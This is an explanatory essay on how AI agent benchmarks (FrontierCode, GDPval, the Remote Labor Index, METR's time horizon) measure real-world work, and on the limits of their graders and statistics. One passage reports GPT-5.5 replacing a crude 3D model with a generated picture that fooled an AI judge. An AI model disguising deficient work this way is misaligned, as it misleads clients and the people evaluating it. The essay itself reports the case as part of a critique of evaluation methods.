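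A maintainer's criteria can catch problems that ordinary tests miss. In one task, the agent had to create a helper called LOG_WARNING and use it for every warning a program prints. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the helper and printed the others directly. The program's output was correct, but if somebody later changed the helper to send warnings to a file, only the first line of each would go there. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the solution failed.

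A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. One that clears them all gets the weighted share of the rubric it satisfies. The benchmark's score is the average, so

score = share of solutions that clear every blocker × average rubric mark of those solutions

A score of 48% could mean that 60% of solutions were mergeable, with an average mark of 80%, or that 50% were, with an average of 96%. The share that a maintainer would supposedly merge is therefore at least as high as the score, and usually higher. Cognition also calculates this share separately as a pass rate, which is the better figure to quote in a claim about mergeable code.

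### FrontierCode 2.0

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) describes a harder version of the benchmark. Compared with version 1.1, its tasks come from 55% more projects and have 43% more blocking criteria, and its reference solutions change 89% more lines of code. Many of the new criteria test thoroughness. For example, if the task description mentions a bug in one place and the same bug exists in similar code nearby, the agent should fix both.

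Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on version 1.1 and 45.5% on version 2.0, while Kimi K3, an open-weight model, fell from 44.2% to 17.7%. The gap between them grew from about 10 points to about 28. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest score in its comparison.

The maintainers chose the tasks by hand to be difficult, so the results don't show that maintainers would refuse half of what Fable 5.2 writes. The choice of tasks greatly affects the score. In the first version, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Neither set was a random sample of the issues that projects receive.

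### Whether the grader agrees with maintainers

Cognition has published some evidence on the grader's accuracy, but it doesn't compare the grader with real merge decisions. Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement over other benchmarks, based on an analysis of agents' attempts. They describe this once as a lower "false positive rate" than SWE-bench Pro's and elsewhere as 81% fewer "misclassification errors", which would also include failing code that should have passed. The figure is relative, so FrontierCode's error rate would be about 6% if the other benchmark's was 30%, and about 2% if it was 10%.

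Cognition's process for building the rubrics gives some further reassurance. Each rubric's author tried to pass it with a deliberately bad solution, wrote a valid solution unlike the reference one to see if it would fail, and then wrote four more that should earn different scores. Another developer and a Cognition researcher reviewed the result. This should catch many faults, but the person who wrote the rubric also wrote most of the solutions that tested it, and agents will produce both good and bad code that the author didn't think of.

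The grader may also be stricter than the projects themselves. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged. Cognition's reviewers had often found subtle faults in the merged code, including a security vulnerability they reported to the maintainers. A higher standard may well be better for users, but then the benchmark measures whether code meets that standard, not whether a maintainer would merge it. Cognition could create a baseline like METR's by running the originally merged human changes through its own grader, wherever a task comes from a single pull request, and publishing how many pass. If only 60% did, a score of 49.1% would look rather impressive.

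Berndt, Ralph and colleagues (2026), in *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools*, examined nine benchmarks, including FrontierCode version 1.1. They had to infer what FrontierCode was meant to measure, and settled on "coding capability", meaning the ability to produce code that a human reviewer would merge. They consider rubrics a good starting point for measuring code quality, but think researchers still need to validate the scores. They left FrontierCode out of their analysis of task attributes because its tasks are not public.

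Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination, which is sensible given what happened to SWE-bench Verified, but this means outsiders can't inspect them. Cognition also gave the tasks and rubrics their final review, and it sells Devin, a coding agent that benefits from a good result. *FrontierCode 1.1*, a page by the research group Epoch AI, lists Devin among the harnesses in which Cognition ran models for that version. Epoch AI collects benchmark results and takes its FrontierCode scores from Cognition's leaderboard, so its page is not an independent check.

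A direct test would take fairly little work compared with 40 hours on every task, and it wouldn't require making the tasks public. Cognition could give 200 agent-written solutions to maintainers of the same projects who had no part in writing the rubrics, and hide the grader's verdicts from them. Two maintainers should review each solution, because a grader can't be expected to agree with maintainers more often than maintainers agree with each other. An outside body could choose the solutions and publish how often the grader passed code that both maintainers rejected, and how often it failed code that both would merge.

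## Agents' work compared with that of paid professionals

No automated test can tell whether a floor plan or a sales forecast is good. For such work, two benchmarks, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, have people judge whether an agent's version is as good as a professional's finished work. Their results for the same model can differ widely. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports that GPT-5.5 equalled or beat professionals in 84.9% of comparisons on GDPval. On the Remote Labor Index, it completed 6.3% of projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

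### How OpenAI built GDPval

For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. In each sector, they looked for the five mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages. An occupation counted as mostly digital if GPT-4o labelled at least 60% of its tasks in the O*NET database as digital, with tasks weighted by factors such as importance and frequency. This gave 44 occupations, including software developers and audio technicians, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

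People from these occupations wrote the tasks, basing them on their own work. They had 14 years of experience on average, and OpenAI accepted fewer than a tenth of applicants. Each task includes a request, usually some reference files, and the expert's own finished work, such as a report, spreadsheet, slide deck or drawing. In one task, an audio technician must draw a one-page stage plan for a touring band, showing where every microphone and monitor goes, with numbered lists of inputs and outputs. Other people reviewed each task five times on average. A task takes an expert about seven hours on average.

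The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 per occupation. OpenAI published 220 of them, five per occupation, and the scores come from these.

### Blind comparison by experts

To grade a model, OpenAI gave another expert in the same occupation the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables to rank. Each model attempted each task three times, and three experts graded each attempt, making 1,980 comparisons per model. A comparison took more than an hour on average.

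Like METR, OpenAI tried to hide which work came from an AI, but it did not fully succeed. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that Grok sometimes referred to itself by name, Claude often wrote in the first person, and OpenAI's models often used em dashes.

The usual headline figure is the share of comparisons that the model won or tied. A score of 50% means the model equals the professional only if there are no ties. If a model wins 30 comparisons out of 100, ties 40 and loses 30, it is level with the professional, but both score 70%. Counting each tie as half a win would give both 50%. Readers therefore need to know how much of GPT-5.5's 84.9% came from ties.

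Experts often disagreed about the same deliverable. Patwardhan and colleagues scored a win for the model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and defined the agreement between two experts as 1 minus the difference between their scores. Agreement averaged 71%, compared with the 50% expected if two people picked winners by coin toss. A single verdict is therefore weak evidence, but the total over 1,980 verdicts is much steadier.

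In the first results, from October 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 ranked first, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons with professionals' work. It did especially well on formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. An overall preference combines these qualities, so the top-ranked model may not suit every buyer. A firm that needs correct accounts might have been better off with GPT-5.

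### How the Remote Labor Index collects and judges projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses work from the freelance market as its standard. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which own the benchmark, recruited 358 freelancers through advertisements on the freelancing platform Upwork. The freelancers supplied 550 projects they had already done, for an average of $41 each. After cleaning these up and adding some from other sources, the researchers had 240 projects.

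Each project has a client's brief, the input files and the professional's deliverable. The freelancers also reported how long the work took and what it cost, usually the price a client had paid and otherwise a fair price for redoing the work. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few very large projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633. Much of the work is visual or audible, including animations, 3D models, architectural plans, logos, games and music. One client wants an engagement ring redesigned around a different cut of stone, with a new 3D model and realistic pictures in two colours of gold.

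A judge compares the agent's deliverable with the professional's and decides whether "a reasonable client" would accept it as the commissioned work. If the professional left out something minor, the judge should excuse the same omission by the agent. Judges have about 20 minutes per project, and if they find a flaw that makes the work unusable, they stop and fail it. Three judges evaluate each project, and the automation rate is the share of projects where a majority finds the agent's work acceptable and at least as good as the professional's.

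Unlike GDPval's experts, these judges know which deliverable is the professional's, which could make them harsher on the agent's. Two of the researchers re-examined 50 randomly chosen comparisons and found none where the judges had wrongly rejected the agent's work. But a sample of 50 can't rule out a wrongful rejection rate of up to 5.8%, and the best agent's score at the time was only 2.5%. The researchers also audited every success, so in the early scores, work that was wrongly accepted was more likely to be caught than work that was wrongly rejected.

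Mazeika and colleagues report that judges agreed 94.4% of the time. That is higher than GDPval's 71%, but it doesn't show that the judges were more reliable, because when nearly all the work fails, judges will agree on nearly all of it whatever their skill. Two judges who each accepted 3% of projects at random would agree about 94% of the time, but only about half the time if they each accepted 41%. The researchers expected agreement to fall as agents improved, so the benchmark's owners need to measure it again now that agents succeed more often.

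### From 6 projects to 99

When the benchmark appeared in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects. Those projects were worth $1,720 of the total $143,991, or 1.2%, so they were worth less on average than the rest. In mid-2026 the Center for AI Safety added three models, the best of which, Claude Fable 5, reached 15.8%. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* listed scores for four newer models, including 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

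| Agent or model | Automation rate | Projects completed, of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The margin of error on 41.3% is about plus or minus 6 points, so chance can't explain the increase. Better harnesses explain some of it. In 2025 one of the harnesses stopped agents after an hour by default, and no attempt cost more than $30. By mid-2026 the Center for AI Safety was allowing up to 24 hours and a budget of $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5. It also added a second agent that criticised each deliverable as a demanding client would, and the first agent then revised its work. The increase from 2.5% to 15.8% therefore reflects improvements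 in whole systems, and some of it would probably have occurred even with the old models.

If Fable 5 had spent the full $150 budget on every project, each accepted deliverable would have cost about $950 ($150 ÷ 0.158), more than the average project's price of $633. Actual spending was lower because the owners set the limit so that few projects would reach it. At a success rate of 41.3%, spending $150 per attempt would come to about $360 per accepted deliverable.

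### AI graders in place of experts

Each comparison in GDPval takes an expert more than an hour, so evaluating one model takes roughly 2,000 hours of experts' time. OpenAI therefore built an automated grader from GPT-5. The grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, compared with 71% agreement between experts.

The AI grader and human experts make different kinds of mistake, which the five-point gap doesn't show. Experts differ in their tastes, such as whether they like dense slides, and these differences partly cancel over many comparisons. A single AI grader with a bias towards dense slides will apply it to every task. Patwardhan and colleagues found that their grader agreed less well with experts on the work of capable OpenAI models, and they cite earlier evidence that models favour their own output. They also excluded 12 of the 220 tasks as unsuitable for the automated grader, and they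 still recommend human experts.

The Center for AI Safety ran a more revealing test. It built an AI judge that opens both deliverables in real applications, and adjusted its strictness until it matched the human result for four older models, a combined 3.3%. It then applied the same judge to two newer models:

| Model | Human judges | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

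The AI judge overstated both models' results by a factor of two or three. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and supply a 3D model and realistic pictures of it. The 3D model was crude and had no surface textures, so GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce a good-looking picture instead. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file and look at the shapes, and current agents are often bad at operating 3D software. The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it can help track progress, but a client can't rely on it to measure how much of the work is acceptable.

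Agreement with the human graders on older models thus did not guarantee agreement on newer ones. For the same reason, readers should check who graded the 41.3%. Scale AI's human evaluators grade the results that the benchmark's owners publish, while Anthropic's table refers readers to the model's system card for its methods.

AI judges grade the work in the latest ranking on GDPval's tasks, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*. Claude Opus 5.5 is first with 1866 points, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. The margins of error are around 26 points, so these three are effectively tied. The points are Elo ratings, a measure from chess, and the difference between two ratings predicts how often one side beats the other.

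Each comparison is between the deliverables of two AI models, with their names hidden, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. One judge from a panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 decides each comparison, and a tie counts as half a win for each side. *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns From Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks* describes the first version, in which Gemini 3 Pro did all the judging. The panel is an improvement because it reduces the influence of any one judge's preferences, though not of preferences that all three share.

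The larger problem for a claim about useful work is that the comparison no longer includes professionals. Artificial Analysis fixes the scale by giving DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1600 points. Opus 5.5 leads that model by 266 points, so by the usual Elo formula it should win about 82% of comparisons between the two. This lead doesn't show how either model would do against an accountant. A version from June 2026 did have a human reference point, with experts' deliverables at roughly 1000, according to the systems-analysis.ru wiki article *GDPval-AA v2*. Artificial Analysis could include the experts' deliverables as another competitor, but AI judges would still decide whether the models had beaten them.

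### Why the same model scores 84.9% and 6.3%

Task length probably explains little of the gap between agents' results on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, even though the average Remote Labor Index project takes a professional about four times as long as a GDPval task. On GDPval, models did best on tasks of under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones. But the Center for AI Safety found that success on the Remote Labor Index did not fall as projects got longer, and if anything rose slightly. Some digital art takes a person hours but an agent only minutes, while transcribing a piece of music can be quick for a skilled person and still too hard for an agent.

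The two benchmarks' results may also differ because their graders answer different questions. GDPval's experts choose the better of two deliverables, so a mediocre report can win if the professional's is worse. The other benchmark's judges must also find the work good enough for a client. GDPval's own data suggest that this apparently stricter standard isn't the main reason for the difference. OpenAI asked other experts to review deliverables that had lost when GPT-5 was compared with professionals. They rated about 29% of these bad or catastrophic and thought another 23% were better than the professional's. Most of the rest were acceptable but weaker than the professional's.

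About 70% of GPT-5's losing work on GDPval was therefore usable. Its win rate was 39%, so if all its winning work was usable too, about 82% of its work was usable (39% + 0.7 × 61%). On the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5 completed 1.7% of projects. Grading GDPval by whether the work is acceptable would apparently have widened the gap between the two benchmarks' results.

The kind of work seems to matter much more. Mazeika and colleagues had a language model sort the tasks and found that GDPval consists mainly of software, research and writing, whereas most of their own projects fall outside those categories. Agents in 2025 could already write reports and make simple data visualisations, but their videos stopped after 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes and their floor plans didn't match the client's sketches. In about 400 evaluations, the researchers found poor quality in 45.6% of deliverables, missing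 parts in 35.7% and corrupt or unusable files in 17.6%.

Many projects also have several parts, and one bad part can make the whole project fail. In one project, the client wants three bathroom designs with pictures from several angles, six furniture layouts, plans for lighting, electrical equipment and flooring, and a clean digital copy of the original floor plan. Suppose a project has ten independent parts, and an agent gets each one right 84% of the time. It would complete the whole project about 17% of the time. At 92% per part, it would complete 43%. A modest improvement in each part could therefore produce a jump like the one from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, which were released about two months apart. On GDPval, by contrast, a report with one weak chart can still be better overall than the professional's.

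The last difference is that Mazeika and colleagues excluded content writing and related categories, because AI could already do many of those projects and including them would have been uninformative. This is sensible for tracking progress, but it lowers the score as an estimate of how much freelance work agents can do. If writing made up a fifth of all freelance jobs and the best agent could do 80% of them, its 2025 score would have been 18% instead of 2.5%. The researchers reply that they excluded whole categories and never dropped an individual project because a model had solved it. That avoids this bias within the remaining categories, but not in an estimate for the whole market.

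No one seems to have measured how much each of these differences contributes. OpenAI could partly answer this with little extra work by asking GDPval's experts, after they have ranked the deliverables, whether they would accept each one as it stands.

### Who can use which score

A manager who already reads and corrects junior staff's drafts will learn more from GDPval. If experts often prefer an agent's report to a professional's, the agent's draft is probably a good starting point, even if the manager has to fix a chart. Mazeika and colleagues similarly argue that GDPval's results show AI could do a lot to help people with their work, but can't show how much it could complete by itself. They own a rival benchmark, but the criticism seems fair, and Patwardhan and colleagues themselves mainly discuss savings from models working under expert oversight.

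Scale AI says it chose freelance projects for the Remote Labor Index because they give the clearest view of what agents can do on their own. The index counts an animation that is nine tenths finished as a failure. This makes sense for a client who has neither the skill nor the time to finish it, because the animation may be worthless to them. But the score greatly understates the agent's value to an animator who could finish the work in an hour.

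Neither overall score applies directly to a particular buyer. The Remote Labor Index has 240 projects across 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, or about ten per category. An architect can't conclude that Fable 5.2 would complete 41% of architectural projects. Mazeika and colleagues argue that their mix of work is closer to the real market than GDPval's, but they inferred the market's mix from Upwork's list of categories, not from the number of jobs in each. They acknowledge that actual jobs include a larger share of software work, which agents tend to be better at.

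OpenAI, which owns GDPval, has a commercial interest in the results because it sells several of the models it tested. But a competitor's model came top in the first results it published, and it released the 220 tasks so that others could repeat the work. The owners of the Remote Labor Index keep 230 of their 240 projects private, and Cognition keeps FrontierCode's tasks private. Outside pages such as Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* therefore rely on the owners' leaderboards.

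### From equal output to replacing the professional

Scale AI introduced the Remote Labor Index by asking whether AI can automate jobs. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, describes the rise in scores more narrowly, as an improvement in automating online freelance projects. Clark co-founded Anthropic, whose models lead the benchmark, so he has an interest in how the scores are read, but the evidence supports his narrower claim and little beyond it. An agent that produces an equally good deliverable cannot necessarily replace the professional.

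First, somebody has to work out what is needed. Graders rated 89% of GDPval's requests as well specified. To test how much models depend on that detail, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out information such as where to find particular data in the files. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Newer models may cope better, but the standard GDPval score wouldn't measure this because it is based on the full requests.

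Professionals also talk to their clients. The Remote Labor Index excludes work that requires this, such as tutoring, along with work that requires a team. On the remaining projects, the researchers told agents not to ask questions. The freelancer who did the original job could have asked the client about preferences, shown a draft and revised it. The freelancer also provided the brief after finishing the job, so it may include answers that the client gave only during the work, which would spare the agent part of what the freelancer had to do.

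A good average can also hide the work it takes to find failures and recover from them. GPT-5 produced GDPval deliverables about 90 times as fast as experts, but Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that an expert who reviewed each one and redid the unsatisfactory ones would work only 1.12 times as fast as without GPT-5.

That estimate leaves out the damage from serious mistakes that reviewers miss. About 3% of the GPT-5 deliverables that lost to a professional's were catastrophic, for example because they insulted a customer or recommended fraud. Since GPT-5 lost around 61% of comparisons, these made up nearly 2% of all its deliverables. A professional's version cost $361 on average and a review cost $86, so using GPT-5 could save at most $275 per deliverable. If the reviewer missed every catastrophic one, an average loss of about $15,000 on each would wipe out the savings from all the others.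 A loss that large is plausible for a tax filing or a diagnosis, but unlikely for a birthday invitation. Professionals make catastrophic mistakes too, and GDPval has no comparable figure for them, so it isn't clear that GPT-5 was the riskier choice.

The owners acknowledge much of this. Patwardhan and colleagues note that their benchmark has few tasks per occupation, lacks interaction and leaves out work that depends on tacit knowledge or proprietary software. They say they plan more interactive versions. Mazeika and colleagues write that an agent that scores 100% might still do worse than people on the kinds of work they excluded. But they argue that an AI able to automate all current remote work, without being overfitted to it, would probably have general skills and could take over new jobs as they appear. This may well be right, but a score on 240 projects cannot by itself establish that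 an agent has such skills. The owners would first have to show that the score carries over to the excluded work.

The comparison can also be unfair to agents. In the Remote Labor Index, the professional's deliverable is the reference, so it in effect scores 100%. Another freelancer given the same brief, with no chance to ask questions or revise the work, would surely fail some projects, just as METR's maintainers rejected a third of the human fixes their projects had once merged. The benchmark's owners could create a baseline like METR's by hiring another freelancer for each of 50 projects and mixing the freelancers' work with the agents'. If the freelancers completed 60%, Fable 5.2's 41.3% would be much closer to professional performance than it now appears.

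## Whether scores agree with each other and predict other results

Hiring freelancers or accountants to judge agents' work is slow and expensive. Statistical tests are cheaper, because many need only a table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The owner of the invoice benchmark could compare its scores with those on another bookkeeping benchmark and on chess puzzles. The owner could also check whether the invoice scores predict results on invoices the agents haven't seen.

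Such a test usually produces a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. A rank correlation uses only each model's rank. It is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order, −1 if they put them in opposite orders, and around 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

Two sets of scores can correlate perfectly and still be far apart. If every model scored exactly 50 points lower on live invoices than on the benchmark, the correlation would be perfect, but the benchmark would still badly mislead a buyer. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index could rank all models identically even though GPT-5.5's scores on them are very different. An owner who reports a correlation should also report how far the predicted scores were from the actual ones.

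### What ten models can prove

Suppose the owner has results for ten models, and their invoice scores correlate 0.8 with their scores on the other bookkeeping benchmark. That sounds like strong agreement. To find the margin of error, statisticians convert the correlation r to a scale on which its error is roughly symmetrical:

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)) = 1.10

standard error = 1 ÷ √(10 − 3) = 0.38

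The 95% interval for z runs from 0.36 to 1.84, which converts back to correlations from 0.34 to 0.95. At the bottom of that range the two benchmarks share about 12% of their variation, and at the top about 90%.

| Number of models | 95% interval around a correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 to 0.95 |
| 30 | 0.62 to 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.72 to 0.86 |

If invoice scores correlate 0.6 with chess scores across the same ten models, the confidence interval runs from −0.05 to 0.89, so the owner can't tell whether the invoice benchmark has more in common with bookkeeping than with chess.

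Even these intervals are too narrow if some of the models are closely related, because three versions of one model provide less information than three unrelated models. Differences in release date can also inflate the correlations. In a table that covers three years, the newer models will be better at nearly everything, so nearly all the columns will correlate even if they measure different abilities. The owner can reduce this effect by comparing models released within a few months of each other, but such models are often similar, which makes a low correlation more likely, as happened in a recent competition.

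### A competition with a correlation of −0.13

Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, argue that leaderboards should rank agents by predictive validity instead of average score. By this they mean how well a system's rank on the benchmark's own tasks forecasts its rank on other tasks. Their examples come from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark on maintaining industrial equipment, and they propose three criteria, each a harder test than the one before:

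- Held-out tasks: split the tasks at random and see whether the ranking on one part predicts the ranking on the rest. They consider a pass here uninformative and a failure damning.
- A new subset: rank the systems on five of the benchmark's six groups of tasks, such as those on chillers, and test them on the sixth, such as hydraulic pumps. Repeat this for every group.
- Reworded tasks: change the wording but not the meaning, for example by renaming "Chiller 6" to "Unit-CHX-06" or adding irrelevant details.

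For invoices, the second test could mean leaving out all the suppliers from one country, and the third could mean changing the suppliers' names.

A correlation describes a whole ranking, so it can't by itself put individual systems in order. The paper suggests ranking them by their average score minus two penalties, one for a rank that changes between tests and one for results that vary between tasks. It doesn't specify the size of the penalties. The second penalty uses the interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of the results, which would work badly with pass-or-fail tasks. An agent that passes 70% of them has an interquartile range of 1, the maximum, while one that passes 80% has a range of 0.

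The paper reports no new experiments. Its most striking evidence comes from a 2025 AssetOpsBench competition with 149 registered teams, which Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026) describe in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge*. One track tested how well agents planned their work, and the other tested how well they executed a plan. The organisers took each team's best entry on the public tasks and ran it on hidden ones. In the execution track, the public and hidden rankings had a correlation of −0.13.

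That figure comes from 13 teams, because most of the 149 never produced a scored entry. Its 95% interval runs from about −0.64 to +0.45. The retrospective concludes that public execution scores "carry no signal about hidden performance". This is too strong, because the interval includes a moderate positive correlation. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* treats the result as only suggestive. In the planning track, with 20 teams, the correlation was 0.69.

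A low correlation was likely because the entries were so similar. A single test that reliably separates strong entries from weak ones may still rank similar entries in almost any order. Every team had to use the same language model, LLaMA-3-70B. In the execution track, the planning instructions and specialised agents were also fixed, and teams could change only the code that carried out the plan.

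The tests were also short, with 11 public tasks and 11 hidden ones. Each task was worth about nine points, and the 13 teams had only five different public scores. The public leader fell from 72.73 on the public tasks to 45.45 on the hidden ones, equivalent to a drop from 8 tasks out of 11 to 5. Two other teams rose from the equivalent of 5 tasks to 7. Choosing each team's best public entry made the comparison less reliable, because a team could submit up to 50 times and its best result was probably partly luck.

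A simple model shows how similarity and short tests combine. If two tests measure the same ability and are equally noisy, then

expected correlation = variance of true ability ÷ (variance of true ability + variance due to luck)

For an entry that succeeds on about 55% of tasks, luck moves its score on an 11-task test by about 15 points (one standard deviation). If the entries' true success rates vary by only about 5 points (also one standard deviation), the expected correlation between scores on two such tests is 25 ÷ (25 + 225), or 0.10. If the rates vary by about 25 points, the expected correlation on the same tests is 625 ÷ (625 + 225), or 0.74. With 110 tasks per test, the expected correlation for the more similar entries would rise to about 0.53.

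This affects one of the paper's thresholds, 0.85, below which a rank correlation counts as support for the view that rankings don't transfer. With 11 tasks, the correlation would usually fall below 0.85 even for the varied field in the example. Before blaming the benchmark for a low correlation, an owner should work out how high it could be given the noise. But the low correlation still matters to someone choosing among those 13 entries, because the public ranking would have been little help.

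Other findings in the paper are harder to attribute to similar entries. It cites an analysis of six agent benchmarks in which the correlations between rankings ranged from 0.32 to 0.85. In another set of industrial tasks, the pass rate was 84.1% on bearings but 42.7% on motors. Rephrasing requests vaguely, as a machine operator might, cut the pass rate from 80.6% to 48.6%.

All three proposed criteria compare one part of a benchmark with another. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that they have no data connecting the rankings to results at real plants, such as how often operators override the agent or how many false alarms it raises. Meeting all three criteria would provide good evidence that a benchmark's scores predict performance on similar tasks, but none that they predict performance on the job.

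### What agreement among benchmarks leaves out

Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. The index uses item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, to give each model a capability score and each benchmark two numbers, one for its difficulty and one for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The method adjusts all these numbers together until they reproduce the known results as closely as possible. Models can then be compared on one scale even if they were run on different benchmarks, as pupils can when some sit an easier exam.

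When combining benchmark scores into an index works well, it shows that the benchmarks have a common factor, meaning that models that do well on some tend to do well on the others. This is useful for tracking general progress and spotting odd results. But it doesn't show that the common factor is usefulness at work, because all the benchmarks may leave out the same things. For example, suppose two agents have equal scores on forty benchmarks, all of which state their tasks completely. Asked to "sort out the Meyer invoice" when there are two Meyers, one agent asks which is meant and the other guesses. Their scores wouldn't reflect this difference, and adding another benchmark of the same kind would make the index more precise without revealing it.

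Two benchmarks could also agree closely because they share a source of error. Many customer-service tests, for example, use a language model to play the customer, and tests that use the same model could be wrong in the same way. Caban cites a study that compared simulated customers with real people in four countries. Agents' success rates varied by up to 9 points depending on which model played the customer, and the simulations understated agents' performance on hard tasks and overstated it on moderately difficult ones.

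Owners can use an index of general capability to check whether their benchmark adds information. Suppose two models have the same index score, which predicts that both will score 70% on an invoice benchmark, but one scores 80% and the other 60%. If accountants also accept more of the first model's entries, and this pattern holds for many such pairs, the benchmark measures something about bookkeeping that the index misses. If accountants accept both models' entries equally often, a buyer could ignore the invoice benchmark and use the index.

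### Success on every try

Agreement between tests is little evidence of whether an agent will succeed every time. An agent with an independent 70% chance of passing each task on each try will pass all eight of eight tries on only about 6% of tasks (0.7⁸), while one that always passes the same 70% of tasks will do so on 70%. The second agent is far easier to use because a firm can learn which tasks not to give it.

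Real agents fall between these extremes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports GPT-5's results on a group of tasks where its average success rate was about 50%. GPT-5 always succeeded on around a third of these tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance on each task in the last third, it would succeed eight times in a row on about 33% of the whole group, compared with 0.4% if it had a 50% chance on every task.

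*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency on questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. Eighteen models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic answered every question six times, without tools. The strictest measure is the chance that a model gets all four questions in a family right on four tries each, for 16 correct answers in all.

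The researchers calculate this from the six answers. If c of the six are right, the chance that four picked at random are all right is the number of ways to choose four from the c right answers, divided by 15, the number of ways to choose four from six. With five right answers, the chance is 5 ÷ 15, so one wrong answer in six reduces the family's result to a third, even if the model always answers the other three questions correctly.

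The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% on the strict measure. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% and 92.4%. If its errors had been spread evenly over all the questions, it would have got only about 70% of them right on all 16 tries, so it must fail repeatedly on a few questions and almost never on the others. Small differences on a single try can become large on the strict measure. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on the strict measure, although 4.4 of those points came from refusals to answer.

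The researchers kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had got wrong, so these results don't show that models fail 14% of everyday questions. Four people answered each original question, and all four were right on 86 of the 136, or 63%. The five best models got all four tries right on 94% to 98% of individual questions. The comparison is loose, since four people differ more than four tries by one model, but it gives no reason to think that a person would do better on the strict measure.

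Two other findings are useful for designing an agent benchmark. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, which should worry an office that receives photographed invoices, though an agent with tools might be able to enlarge the picture. Failing one question only weakly predicted failing its variants, with correlations of 0.09 to 0.20 within each family of variants for the twelve best models. If the same were true of 200 invoices made from 20 templates, they would supply as much information as roughly 70 to 110 independent invoices, compared with 20 if all invoices from the same template gave the same result. The benchmark's owner would have to measure this correlation, because it may be different for longer tasks.

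### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which an agent succeeds half the time. To measure task length, METR pays skilled people to do the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve that gives the chance of success for each task length. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

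METR compares a two-hour horizon to what a new hire or contractor with little background knowledge could do in two hours. The figure doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours, or that it can do whatever an employee does in that time. METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and come with clear instructions and automatic checks.

The measure depends heavily on its longest tasks, which are the hardest to time. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), 31 of the 228 tasks would take people eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of these and estimated the rest. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours on those tasks were unreliable.

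The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR expanded the set from 170 to 228, its estimate of the doubling time for horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Two other analyses question the conversion from human time to difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the assumptions about human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short, so the speed of progress is better established than any particular horizon.

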